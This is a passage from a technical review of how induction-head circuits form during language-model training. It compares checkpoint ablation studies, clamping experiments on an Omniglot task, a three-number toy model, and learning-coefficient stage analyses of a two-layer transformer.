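*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of circuits across public checkpoints. It covers all 154 checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One of its four tasks was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Induction heads help with this task, as do "name-mover" heads, which copy the right name to the output.

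Patching every connection would have been too slow, so they used gradients to estimate how much the loss would change if they corrupted each one. They looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. Finally, they scored the heads in that set for induction and other functions, and tracked the total over training.

In most of the models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens. Name-mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion, during or just before the rise in performance on the task. The induction date rests only partly on ablation, because estimated patching effects select the heads but the curve plots a score of their behaviour. The date is also coarse. The nearest checkpoints are at about 1.1, 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens, so a rise just after 2 billion would look the same as one at 4 billion. Still, the date is compatible with Xu's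 measurements of Pythia 1B.

The search can also give misleading results early in training. If a model can't yet do a task, there is little performance for a circuit to explain, and Tigges and colleagues warn that circuits found at such checkpoints are generally not meaningful. They ran their more direct tests, with path patching, only after every type of head had appeared, so those tests show what happened after the circuit formed but not when it formed.

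Even so, they show that a circuit can outlast its individual heads. In the 160-million-parameter model, one name-mover head appeared after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped copying names at 30 billion, yet performance on the task held up. For each step of the circuit, Tigges and colleagues calculated

$$\frac{\text{effect of ablating the heads thought to carry out the step}}{\text{effect of ablating all heads that could influence it}}.$$

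This share stayed fairly stable, generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that directly determine the answer. When one head stopped performing its function, others evidently took over. A model can therefore acquire a function long before a particular head in the final circuit starts to perform it.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) examines a related circuit in OLMo-2, another model family with public checkpoints, at six checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter model and five of the 7-billion one. In some of its prompts, two labels each appear twice, and the model has to repeat the right one. Disabling sixteen duplicate-token heads removed the right label's advantage at every checkpoint. At the smaller model's earliest checkpoint, after 21 billion tokens, that advantage fell from +0.11 to −1.96.

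The model's ability to copy a repeated label therefore depended on those heads by 21 billion tokens, but there is no earlier checkpoint to show when this began. The smaller model later learned to stop giving a label that had appeared only once, at some point between 315 and 839 billion tokens. The same test on Pythia 1.4B did not reveal the order, because that model performed at chance at all six checkpoints.

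Checkpoint schedules designed for other questions may start too late to show induction circuits forming. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses activation patching to study how Pythia models process grammar at steps 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 143,000. By step 1,000, or about 2.1 billion tokens, Pythia 1B already has at least one strong induction head. The same design could follow the circuit's later development, but capturing its onset would require adding Pythia's earlier checkpoints at steps 256 and 512.

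### Dependence and cause

Barez and colleagues point out that ablating an induction head in a fully trained model shows that the behaviour depends on the head at that checkpoint, but not that the circuit's formation caused the ability to develop. Repeating the ablation throughout training shows when the dependence begins, but it doesn't show what delayed the circuit's formation or what allowed it.

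Singh and colleagues illustrate the problem by using patching to repair a head instead of disabling it. At each checkpoint of an ordinary training run, they gave a head perfect attention and measured the remaining loss. When the induction head has perfect attention, the model only has to copy the right label. The loss fell earlier in this case than when a previous-token head had perfect attention, which suggests that copying develops before the rest of the circuit. But both losses still fell suddenly, whereas copying improves smoothly if the induction head has perfect attention from the start of training.

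## Clamping parts of the circuit during training

In a clamped training run, the researcher makes part of the circuit work perfectly from the first step, so the model only has to learn the rest. If the circuit then forms much sooner, or gradually instead of suddenly, learning the clamped part was one of the things that had delayed it.

Singh and colleagues developed the method to study how induction heads form. They compare it to optogenetics, a neuroscience technique that controls chosen nerve cells with light.

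### The two-choice task

In a training sequence such as "A 0 B 1 A", A and B are images of Omniglot characters, 0 and 1 are labels, and the right answer is 0. Singh and colleagues used 50 characters with one image of each. For every sequence they drew two labels at random from a set of five, so the model can't memorise a character's label and has to get it from the context. There are 78,400 different training sequences, and only the prediction after the last image counts towards the loss.

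The loss stays near 0.69 nats while the model is still guessing between the two labels in the sequence. The trained model can label characters that were not in its training data, and it also works on pairs of labels that never occurred together in training, so it has learned the general rule.

### Training with one induction head

The finished model can solve the task without most of its eight induction heads. To find out whether the extra heads matter during training, Singh and colleagues retrained the model from the same initial weights once for each head, with all other second-layer heads switched off. Every version eventually solved the task almost perfectly, but the loss fell later than in the full model, so the extra heads make the loss fall earlier.

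Head 3 learned fastest when trained alone and was also the first to form in the full model. The other heads didn't keep the same order. Head 1 formed second in the full model but was the third slowest when trained alone. The presence of Head 3 may explain this, since training Head 3 with any one other head gave a loss curve close to the full model's. However, the order in these paired runs still didn't match the order in the full model. Tests of whether later heads form mainly to correct the mistakes of earlier ones gave evidence for and against. Either way, when a head forms depends partly on which other heads are forming.

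### What happens when each part is supplied

The main experiments used a minimal version of the model, with only Head 3 in the second layer. Its loss still falls suddenly. The researchers supplied different combinations of the circuit's five steps: previous-token attention (1), copying forward (2), reading from the stream (3), matching (4) and copying to the output (5).

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
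|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token (step 1) | Steps 2 to 5 | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token layer (steps 1 and 2) | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying (step 5 and the value part of step 3) | Previous-token layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
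| Previous-token layer and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential fall |
| Previous-token layer and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential fall |

These figures measure how long the drop lasts, not when it begins. The "iterations" are probably training sequences rather than weight updates, because an appendix measures the same runs in sequences seen. At 32 sequences per update, 200,000 sequences would be about 6,250 updates.

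The simplest clamp fixes one first-layer head so that it always attends only to the preceding token. This gives the head a perfect score on a measure that researchers often use to track the circuit, yet it hardly changes the loss curve. Learning the previous-token head's attention pattern is therefore not the main cause of the delay. When the researchers fixed all eight first-layer heads this way, learning became much slower, probably because some of those heads normally bring information that helps with copying.

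Supplying the whole previous-token layer takes two passes through the model. In the first, the second layer receives "A A 0 B A" instead of "A 0 B 1 A". Every position except the final image now holds the item before it, as it would if the first layer worked perfectly. Head 3 can therefore locate the right label by attending to the A in second place. The researchers store this attention pattern and apply it in a second pass to the original sequence, where the second item is the label 0. This makes the task slightly easier than the real one, because information about each item and the one before it never has to share the residual stream.

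One clamp supplies matching by fixing Head 3's attention entirely on the correct label. Another supplies copying by using the head's attention scores for the two labels directly as the model's logits for those labels, so the model's answer is the label the head attends to more.

From these results, Singh and colleagues conclude that three subcircuits have to develop together:

- the previous-token layer (steps 1 and 2)
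- the query-key match (the query and key parts of step 3, and step 4)
- copying (the value part of step 3, and step 5).

Earlier explanations had concentrated on the previous-token layer and matching, and treated copying as easy. The evidence is strong for copying, which the model learns smoothly when the other parts are in place, and fairly strong for matching. It is less direct for the previous-token layer, because no clamp leaves that layer as the only part to learn. The main results held for five different sets of initial weights.

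The researchers also tested how accurate the supplied attention has to be. They fixed one second-layer head to split its attention between the right and wrong labels, and let the other heads learn. As they made the split more even, loss still fell smoothly but more slowly, and at an equal split the usual plateau and sudden drop returned. But when the head attended only to the wrong label, the fall was smooth again, because the model had learned to copy both labels from the context and then subtract the wrong one. An induction score based on attention would give this head the lowest possible value, although the model uses it to get the right answer.

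### A worked example with three numbers

To explain why supplying parts changes the curve so much, Singh and colleagues use a toy model in which three vectors have to multiply together to give a target. A version with single numbers is simple enough to solve exactly. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ stand for how far each of the three subcircuits has developed, with 1 meaning complete, and let the loss be

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2.$$

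If any of the three is close to 0, the loss is close to ½ however good the others are. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, $a$ grows at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1-abc),$$

and $b$ and $c$ follow the same rule with the letters exchanged. The growth of each part therefore depends on the other two. If all three start at 0.01, $a$ initially grows at a rate of about 0.0001. Holding $c$ at 1 raises this to about 0.01, and holding both $b$ and $c$ at 1 raises it to about 1.

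Ablating the first subcircuit means setting $a$ to 0, which puts the loss back to ½. The effect of the ablation is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}-\tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2,$$

which grows to ½ by the end of training. We can date $a$ by the time at which this effect reaches half its final size:

| Parts held at 1 | Date of $a$ by ablation |
|---|---|
| None | 98.7 |
| $c$ | 4.2 |
| $b$ and $c$ | 0.34 |

With nothing clamped, the three numbers stay equal to one another, and for most of the run each is very nearly $1/(100-t)$:

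| Time | Value of $a$ | Effect of removing $a$, as a share of its final effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0002% |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.002% |
| 90 | 0.10 | 0.2% |
| 95 | 0.20 | 1.6% |
| 98 | 0.47 | 20% |
| 100 | 0.97 | 99% |

By time 90, each part has grown tenfold, but removing $a$ has only 0.2% of its final effect. The effect rises from 10% to 90% of its final size between times 97.4 and 99.5. The ablation result at time 90 is correct, since the output hardly depends on $a$ then, but it is a poor guide to when $a$ began to develop.

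The plateau is long because training starts close to a saddle point, where the slope of the loss is zero although moving in some directions would lower it. If all three parts equal a small number $\varepsilon$, they lower the loss by about $\varepsilon^3$. If one part is supplied, the reduction is about $\varepsilon^2$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, these reductions are about $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$.

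The exact dates depend on the starting values. If all three parts start at 0.02 instead of 0.01, the unclamped date halves to 48.7, while the date with one part supplied falls only from 4.2 to 3.5. A real transformer also has far more weights, noisy updates and a different training algorithm, so the ratios in this example don't predict those in the Omniglot model.

### What a clamped run can and can't date

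A clamped run shows what the timing of a part's formation depends on, but it doesn't show when that part forms in the normal run. In the scalar example, $a$ reaches 0.29 at time 0.34 when $b$ and $c$ are supplied, but at time 96.6 in the normal run. Similarly, the Omniglot model learns copying smoothly once it has perfect attention, but this doesn't mean it finished learning to copy equally early when it had to learn everything at once.

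Unlike clamping, measurements at successive checkpoints describe the normal training run. But Singh and colleagues call these measurements correlational, even when each one involves an ablation, because they don't show whether the growth of one part caused another to develop.

To illustrate the difference with the scalar example, suppose we take the normal run and set $b$ and $c$ to 1 only when measuring the loss at each point in time. The loss becomes ½(1 − $a$)², which is 0.49 at the start, still 0.41 at time 90 and almost 0 at time 100. When $b$ and $c$ are 1 throughout training, $a$ instead approaches its final value smoothly from the start, so the sudden drop doesn't show that $a$ itself is hard to learn or has parts that depend on each other. In the normal run, $a$ develops late because it can't grow much until $b$ and $c$ do, and repairing them at a checkpoint can't undo that delay.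 This would explain why the repaired losses still fell suddenly in the Omniglot model.

Olsson and colleagues also intervened on training itself by building blended keys into their models, so Barez and colleagues treat that experiment as causal evidence about the formation of induction circuits. It is one of the few such tests on models trained on natural text.

Clamping is harder to apply to large language models, because it requires retraining them and developers often don't release the training data. Each clamped training step takes about three times as much compute as a step of evaluation, but clamped runs may need far fewer steps. In the Omniglot study, an ordinary training run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop, and clamped runs took less.

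### Clamping activations, not weights

An apparently simpler way to supply the first layer is to copy its weights from a finished model and freeze them. Singh and colleagues tried this with three finished models that had started from different random weights. They trained a new second layer on top of each frozen first layer, always starting it from the first model's initial second-layer weights.

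The new second layers learned much faster when the frozen layer came from the finished model with the same initial weights, even though all three frozen layers contained working previous-token heads. This is because a previous-token head can write its information in many different directions in the residual stream, and a second layer has an advantage if it starts out reading from roughly the right ones. Here, that advantage seems to depend on the initial weights.

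Clamping activations avoids most of this problem. The researchers specify what part of the circuit should compute, such as full attention to the correct label, without choosing among the many sets of weights that could compute it. However, they can only clamp steps whose ideal result they can write down. This was feasible for a task with two labels, but it would be harder for heads with less clear roles.

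### More classes or more labels

Singh and colleagues also used clamping to find out why changes in the training data affect when the circuit forms. Increasing the number of character classes and increasing the number of possible labels both delay the drop in loss, so timing alone cannot distinguish their effects.

The comparison was repeated with two of the three subcircuits clamped, so that the model had only matching or only copying to learn. Adding classes slowed only the learning of matching, and adding labels greatly slowed only the learning of copying. This makes sense because telling more characters apart requires more precise matching, and reproducing more labels requires more precise copying. When only the previous-token layer was clamped, the model had to learn both matching and copying. Either change then delayed learning, but the delay no longer showed which of the two was slower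 to learn.

Classes and labels affected the date with most sets of initial weights, although the model sometimes learned 15 labels as quickly as 10. The researchers suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder, but they didn't test this. Their results show that two training runs can have the same date for different reasons.

### Growth during the plateau

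Mathematical studies of simplified transformers support the idea that the circuit develops while the loss is flat. In *How Transformers Get Rich*, Wang, E and colleagues (2024) analysed a two-layer model that has to learn both to repeat the token from a fixed earlier position and to perform induction. They trained the first layer to completion before the second, so the previous-token head was already in place when the induction head started to develop.

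The model quickly learns the easier task. The loss on that task falls by 99% while the loss on induction is still at 99% or more of its starting level. The induction loss then stays on a plateau, but the weight that matches queries to keys grows exponentially throughout:

$$w(t) = \sigma\,\exp\!\left(\Theta\!\left(\frac{w_\ast^{2}\,t}{(1+\alpha)^2L}\right)\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the small initial weight, $w_\ast$ is the weight the model has to reach, $L$ is the sequence length and $\alpha$ is the importance of the easier task relative to induction. The symbol $\Theta$ means that the expression is correct up to a constant factor. The time until the induction loss has fallen by 1% is proportional to

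$$\frac{(1+\alpha)^2\,L\,\log(1/\sigma)}{w_\ast^{2}}.$$

Longer sequences, a smaller initial weight or a more important competing task therefore delay the visible change, even though the weight grows from the start. The same happens in the scalar example when one part is supplied. The two remaining parts then grow exponentially, so the delay depends on the logarithm of the starting value.

Muşat and colleagues reduced an induction circuit to three numbers that measure previous-token attention, matching and copying. They did not train the layers separately. In a simplified model that starts with all weights at zero, they proved that copying always reaches half strength first, followed by matching and then previous-token attention.

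The model can learn copying and matching before previous-token attention, even though the induction head depends on the previous-token head, because an untrained attention head still passes on information. It spreads its attention evenly and outputs an average of everything in the context. That average contains the right label, so learning to copy it to the output lowers the loss a little. The untrained first layer also gives each label a faint trace of the item before it, which is enough for matching to start. Once copying and matching are in place, better previous-token attention is very useful, and the model learns it quickly. The scalar example leaves this out. In that example, a part at zero contributes nothing, so if all three parts started at exactly zero, none would ever grow.

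Previous-token attention is therefore the last part of the circuit to form in this model, and it determines when the circuit is complete. This order agrees with the repair tests on the Omniglot model, in which copying seemed to develop before the rest. It may not hold in language models, where previous-token heads can be useful before any induction head exists. Muşat and colleagues also applied a kind of clamp by holding the model's 16 other adjustable quantities at zero throughout training. The circuit formed in almost the same way and slightly sooner, so it doesn't depend on those quantities in this simple model.

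Experiments on other tasks also show progress during plateaus. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained small transformers on algorithmic problems and found that attention patterns improved before the loss fell. Intervening on attention during training considerably changed the length of the plateau. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes a similar intervention that pushes every head towards the correct pattern throughout training. On one task, a model that made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without the intervention learned in under 1,000 with it, and its loss no longer fell abruptly. This matches the Omniglot result for the induction head's attention. Supplying the previous-token head's attention had little effect in the Omniglot experiment, but a model given that attention still has to learn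 both matching and copying.

For language models, the evidence comes from changing the training data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* reports that researchers took the 100 training steps in which induction heads emerged and replaced influential examples with influential ones from earlier or later in training. All of these worked better than random examples. Induction heads continued to develop even when the researchers masked 95% of the examples in the window. The sudden rise in induction scores therefore doesn't seem to depend on particular examples from that window. The paper describes the process as steady accumulation up to a threshold, which also happens in the scalar example.

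### Interactions that clamping can hide

Simplifying training can remove interactions that affect when a circuit forms. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) studied a one-layer model that has to copy information from several groups of earlier positions. At first, all its heads learned to attend to the most important group. One head then moved to the next group, while the others compensated by changing the information they passed on. At each stage, the model learned where to attend and how to use the information there at the same time.

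Yüksel and colleagues warn that freezing some weights while training others would obscure these interactions. This applies to theories in which layers are trained one at a time, and probably also to clamping experiments that leave only one induction head. Those experiments can show how the three subcircuits depend on one another within a single circuit, but not how competition or cooperation between eight heads changes when each one forms. The mismatch over Head 1 suggests that this effect is real.

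When an induction circuit forms can also depend on a different strategy that uses some of the same parts. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, changed the Omniglot task so that each character kept the same label throughout training. The model could either use induction to read the label from the context or remember it. It learned induction first, but later switched to a mixed strategy of remembering the label and then finding it among the two in the context. The second layer barely changed during the switch, but the first-layer heads went from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one.

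When the researchers randomised the labels so that only induction could work, the model remained on a long plateau. They repeated this training with the second layer and output weights frozen at their final values from the ordinary run. Induction developed quickly, even though the model had stopped relying on it by the end of the ordinary run. The mixed strategy had apparently helped induction to form in the ordinary run by also driving the second layer's development.

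A stricter test used frozen weights from a model trained only on data suited to the mixed strategy. Induction developed only with weights from between about 10 million and 32 million training sequences. Because this clamp fixes weights rather than activations, the result may depend partly on how well the frozen layer fits the new one.

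## How the stage boundaries line up with the circuit in one training run

Hoogland and colleagues tracked both the LLC and the circuit's scores in one training run of the two-layer model, so we can compare the dates from each. The smoothed LLC curve is flat at about steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000. These four boundaries divide the 50,000-step run into stages LM1 to LM5.

| Event | Stage | Steps | LLC during the stage |
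|---|---|---|---|
| The model learns which token tends to follow the current one | LM1 | 0–900 | Rises |
| The model starts to use token positions | LM2 | 900–6,500 | Rises |
| Predictions of common 3- and 4-token sequences improve | LM2 | 900–6,500 | Rises |
| Some first-layer heads attend more to the previous token | LM2 | 900–6,500 | Rises |
| The future circuit heads begin to compose | LM2 | 900–6,500 | Rises |
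| Previous-token scores of heads 0:1 and 0:4 rise | LM3 and LM4 | 6,500–17,000 | Falls, then rises |
| Prefix-matching scores of heads 1:6 and 1:7 rise | LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Rises |
| The ICL score falls, so the model gains more from context | LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Rises |

### What the model learns before induction

In LM1 the model learns bigrams, or pairs of neighbouring tokens. It gets better at finishing words like "tell", which its small vocabulary splits into two tokens. In LM2 it also learns longer sequences, such as the three tokens that make up "Linux".

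Longer sequences are hard to learn without information about each token's position. The two-layer model gets this information from its positional embedding, a learned vector for each position. Hoogland and colleagues set these vectors to zero and found that the loss barely changed at any position they tested until about step 900. After that, the model did worse without them. By step 6,400, the vectors lay roughly along a line, with one direction accounting for 94% of their variation. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that this makes it easier for a head to attend to recent tokens, which a previous-token head has to do.

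The heads that later form the induction circuit also begin to compose in LM2, before any sign of induction appears in the model's outputs or attention patterns. In this stage, the model does get much better at short sequences, and some first-layer heads attend more to the previous token. The early composition may not have served induction at first, because heads 0:1 and 0:4 still seemed to be helping with n-grams at the end of LM3.

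### The same boundary can lead, lag or coincide

Whether an LLC boundary comes early or late depends on which event we compare it with. This table compares the two boundaries around LM3 with the onset of each change in the circuit:

| Onset | Boundary at step 6,500 | Boundary at step 8,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Composition between the circuit heads | Lags by up to 5,600 steps | Lags by 2,000 to 7,600 steps |
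| Rise in the circuit's previous-token scores | Roughly coincides | Lags by up to 2,000 steps |
| Rise in prefix matching and fall in the ICL score | Leads by at least 2,000 steps | Roughly coincides |

The boundary at step 6,500 therefore comes after composition, at the same time as the rise in previous-token attention, and before prefix matching. A researcher could correctly report any of these three results from the same run. Someone who dates the circuit's formation by prefix matching would conclude that the LLC gives an early warning, while someone who dates it by composition would conclude that the warning comes too late.

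"Roughly coincides" here means only that a change begins in the stage that starts at the boundary, because Hoogland and colleagues describe the events by stage. LM4 is 8,500 steps long, so a change in that stage could begin long after the boundary. LM4 also covers 17% of the run, so an event placed at random would fall in it about one time in six. Prefix matching and the ICL score both change in LM4, but these changes are not independent pieces of evidence, because working induction heads improve the ICL score.

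The boundary at step 17,000 is the natural one to compare with the circuit's completion, but it is harder to place. The LLC rises overall both before and after it, so its position probably depends on how flat the curve has to be to count as a boundary. The boundaries at 6,500 and 8,500 are clearer because the LLC starts falling at the first and rising again at the second.

Hoogland and colleagues also estimated the LLC for five runs that differed in initial weights and the order of training data. They found LM1 to LM4 in all five, while LM5 split into two stages in three. These repeats cover the loss and the LLC but not the head scores, so they show that the stages recur, but not that each change in the circuit always falls in the same stage.

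The study compares the LLC with attention, composition and behaviour, not with head ablation. Its only ablation in this model removes the positional embedding, so the study doesn't show when the model began to depend on any of the four circuit heads. Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the stages "roughly coincided" with significant changes in structure and behaviour, and leave establishing a causal connection to future work. An earlier version of the paper had "Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development" in its title, and the published version replaced "Drives" with "and".

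### The fall in the LLC during LM3

The LLC falls by 1.57 in LM3, just before the induction heads form, but rises in every other stage. The fall means that the weights can change more without affecting the loss, and in that sense the model becomes simpler while its previous-token heads develop.

The LLC's fall of 1.57 is small compared with its rise of 22.5 in LM2. In simple cases where the LLC can be calculated exactly, it drops by ½ when an ordinary weight stops affecting the loss. On that scale, the fall would correspond to about three weights out of 3 million. This is only a rough comparison. Researchers estimate the LLC by sampling small random changes to the weights, and the result depends on the settings they choose for the sampling. The theory also assumes a local minimum of the loss, which a model in training has usually not reached. But the stage appears in all five runs, so it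 is unlikely to be just noise in one LLC curve.

Hoogland and colleagues don't know what causes the fall. They suggest that interaction between heads may be involved and that studying the model's mechanisms more closely could help explain it. One possibility is that the model first stores many short sequences separately, then handles some of them with shared previous-token heads, and so depends less on some weights. This would fit the role of heads 0:1 and 0:4 at step 8,500, but it is a guess that the study doesn't test.

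The same study found larger falls in a second transformer, which learns to do linear regression from examples in its context. That model's LLC fell by 12.3 in its third stage and by 44.1 in its fourth. Over the same period, many of the weights in its final normalisation layer, which rescales the residual stream before the output, went to zero. Its prediction then depended on only a few directions in the stream, so changes to many other weights no longer affected the output. Hoogland and colleagues think this explains part of the fall. They report no such collapse in the normalisation weights of LM3.

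The theory behind the LLC allows for falls like these. It describes Bayesian learning, which considers all possible settings of the weights and favours those that fit the data well. With $n$ data points, learning favours the region of weights with the lowest free energy,

$$F \approx n\,\ell + \lambda\log n,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $\lambda$ is the LLC. A region can therefore become preferable by having a lower loss, a lower LLC or both.

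In LM4 the loss falls by 0.40 nats while the LLC rises by 8.62, so the model predicts better but becomes more complex. In LM3 the loss falls by 0.18 nats and the LLC falls too, so both terms improve. The formula doesn't explain why the model simplifies when it does, or which parts become simpler. Hoogland and colleagues point out that existing theories of how networks develop mostly describe growing complexity, and they call a full theoretical account of these stages an open problem.

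### Are the stages discrete?

Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues wrote in an earlier workshop abstract, *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers*, that training divides into "discrete developmental stages". Their later paper calls the stages approximate.

The stronger description had already drawn objections. *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory* (Järviniemi, 2024), a forum post about the theory behind the LLC, presented the two-layer model as an example of discrete phases. A commenter replied that the phases seemed "only roughly discrete" and had a simpler explanation, that some abilities depend on others.

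According to this commenter, the model mostly learns bigrams at first because it is not yet using positions. Once it uses them, it can learn longer sequences. Later a head comes to attend almost entirely to the previous token, and something like induction appears at about the same time. An ability that needs several parts tends to improve along an S-shaped curve, as in the three-number example of clamping. A run in which the model learns several such abilities will seem to have stages, even if the stages differ only in when the necessary parts become available.

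The commenter thinks this explains the results completely and is easier to reason about. It fits the order of events well, since the model uses positions before its previous-token heads develop, and those heads start to develop before prefix matching rises. But it doesn't predict that the LLC falls in LM3.

The disagreement is also about how quickly transitions happen. Järviniemi expected most to take relatively few training steps. The commenter replied that the known ones seem to take more than about 5% of training on a logarithmic scale. LM4 takes about 6% of the two-layer model's run on that scale and 17% of its actual steps. The length of a stage is only a rough guide to the length of the change within it, but the circuit's previous-token scores were already rising in LM3, so the circuit as a whole probably didn't form in a brief jump in this run.

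Part of the dispute comes from the term "phase transition". In the comments on *Announcing Timaeus*, a post introducing the research organisation where Hoogland works, a reader objected that an S-shaped loss curve does not by itself show a phase transition in the physicist's sense. The reader suspected that induction heads produce such curves only because they need several parts. The reply separated two meanings of the term:

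- In a dynamical transition, training moves the weights from the neighbourhood of one critical point of the loss to that of another. A critical point is a place where the slope is zero.
- In a Bayesian transition, the region of weights that best balances fit and simplicity changes as the amount of data grows.

The reply argued that, with enough data, a Bayesian transition should underlie a dynamical one if the later point has a higher LLC. LM4 fits that pattern because its loss falls while its LLC rises. LM3 doesn't, because its loss and LLC both fall, and a region where both are lower is preferred at every amount of data, so the preference never switches. Even for LM4 this is only an analogy, because the loss keeps falling and the model never settles at a critical point. The reply acknowledged that nobody had yet established Bayesian transitions outside toy networks, but expressed fair confidence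 that they exist. *Singular learning theory and bridging from ML to brain emulations* also accepts that induction heads may form without a clear plateau in the loss.

### Changes that the loss curve hides

The commenter under Järviniemi's post also doubted that the LLC was needed to find these stages, because researchers can test a small transformer for each ability at every checkpoint, and almost any test for large changes in the network would detect these changes.

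A co-author of the study replied that some stages are hard to detect by other means. In mid-2023, they had used the free-energy formula to predict stages in which the loss stays roughly constant while the LLC falls. The team then found one such stage (LM3) in the language model and two in the regression model. The co-author said that these changes are arguably not noticeable in the loss curve, and that without the LLC it would be unclear which of thousands of other possible measurements to check.

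We can test this against the published changes in loss and LLC. The stages differ in length and learning slows over time, so it helps to calculate the change each time the number of training steps doubles:

| Stage | Fall in loss per doubling | Change in LLC per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| LM2 | 0.43 nats | +7.9 |
| LM3 | 0.47 nats | −4.1 |
| LM4 | 0.40 nats | +8.6 |
| LM5 | 0.22 nats | +1.1 |

On this scale, the loss fell about as fast in LM3 as in the stages on either side, rather than staying constant as predicted. This still supports the claim that the stage is not visible in the loss curve, since the average loss fell at a similar rate from step 900 to step 17,000 while the LLC changed direction twice.

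The regression model fits the prediction better. Its loss fell by only 0.07 and 0.05 in the two stages where its LLC fell. Hoogland and colleagues also tried standard measures of the loss landscape's curvature on that model, but detected only one of the four stage boundaries with them.

This is a good argument for using the LLC when nobody knows what to look for. It is weaker for the induction circuit, because anyone tracking heads 0:1 and 0:4 would have seen their previous-token scores rise in LM3. In the discussion, Järviniemi agreed that the theory had not yet revealed anything deep about a real model that other methods couldn't, but thought the LLC could show researchers where to look. The commenter doubted that this would work for the behaviours that matter most, which may develop through many small changes spread across the network.

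The changes that a loss curve hides may not fall into a few discrete stages. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that breakthroughs happen often throughout training, but averaging the loss into a single number hides them. Their method, POLCA, splits changes in the loss by direction in weight space, then groups examples whose losses change in similar ways. If breakthroughs are that common, the loss curve misses them, as the author's reply says, but an LLC curve with four boundaries probably misses most of them too. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes, such as the emergence of in-context learning, to appear as separate stages in the LLC of a whole model.

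## Per-head learning coefficients against head ablation

The LLC of a whole model doesn't show which heads are changing. Wang and colleagues therefore estimated it for one attention head at a time, in the same training run of the two-layer model. They also ablated each of the two induction heads throughout that run. This is the most direct comparison available between formation dates based on loss-landscape geometry and those based on disabling heads.

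### The learning coefficient of a single head

A refined LLC restricts the weights, the data or both. The weight-refined LLC varies only one component's weights and holds the others at their current values. The data-refined LLC varies all the weights but uses the loss on a chosen kind of text instead of the training data. The comparison with ablation uses both restrictions, varying only one head's weights and measuring the loss on GitHub code.

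Let $\mathrm{vol}(\epsilon)$ be the volume of settings of the head's weights, near the current ones, that change the loss on the chosen data by less than $\epsilon$. The refined LLC is

$$\lambda = -\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\log_2\frac{\mathrm{vol}(\epsilon/2)}{\mathrm{vol}(\epsilon)}.$$

A head's local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how quickly the range of allowed weight settings shrinks as the loss is required to stay closer to its current value. Suppose a head had a single weight $v$, currently 0, and changing it raised the loss by $v^2$. The settings that keep the rise below $\epsilon$ form an interval of length $2\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Halving $\epsilon$ divides that length by $2^{1/2}$, so the LLC is ½. If the loss rose by $v^4$ instead, it would be flatter near 0 and the LLC would be ¼. If $v$ had no effect on the loss, the LLC would be 0.

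Nobody can calculate this volume for a real head, so Wang and colleagues estimate the LLC by sampling:

1. Start from the weights saved at a checkpoint.
2. Change the head's weights slightly, using the slope of the loss on the chosen data, a pull back towards the starting weights and some random noise. Leave all other weights alone.
3. Record the loss on the chosen data and repeat. They took 200 samples in each of four separate runs of the sampler.
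4. Subtract the checkpoint's own loss from the average recorded loss, and multiply the difference by a constant.

They set the constant to 30, so an estimate of 15 means the sampled changes raised the loss by 0.5 nats on average. They point out that this makes the LLC a kind of ablation. Ordinary ablation replaces a head's output completely, whereas the sampler disturbs the head's weights and tends to avoid changes that raise the loss a lot. Both measures should therefore rise as the model comes to rely on a head, because disabling the head and disturbing it would each raise the loss more.

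Ablation takes much less compute than estimating per-head learning coefficients. For one checkpoint and one dataset, the sampler draws 800 samples per head, or 12,800 for all 16 heads. Ablation takes one evaluation of the altered model per head.

### Why code brings out induction

At step 8,500, the future induction heads 1:6 and 1:7 were still helping to predict simple multigrams. These are common sequences, usually of three or four tokens, that may have other tokens in between. A rise in either head's LLC on ordinary text could therefore come from memorising these sequences instead of from induction.

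Code contains many induction patterns because programs repeat variable names and pieces of syntax. Wang and colleagues correctly predicted that induction heads would have a higher LLC on code than on the training data, and that heads specialising in multigrams rare in code would have a lower one. By the end of training, heads 1:6 and 1:7 had almost the same LLC on the training data, but 1:6 had a clearly higher one on code, which suggested that it had partly specialised in code. Ablation supported this, since the predictions that worsened most without 1:6 involved more punctuation and special characters than those that worsened most without 1:7.

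The LLC curve of the whole model also had a different shape on code, which made the development of induction more prominent. On children's stories, Wikipedia articles, scientific abstracts and several human languages, the curve looked much like the original, only higher or lower.

But choosing code requires knowing in advance to look for induction, so the LLC loses part of its advantage over ablation.

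### Dating heads 1:6 and 1:7

At each checkpoint, Wang and colleagues estimated the LLC on code for 1:6, for 1:7 and for the weights of both heads together. They then compared these curves with three ICL scores:

| Weights in the LLC estimate | ICL score for comparison |
|---|---|
| 1:7 | With 1:6 ablated |
| 1:6 | With 1:7 ablated |
| Both heads | With nothing ablated |
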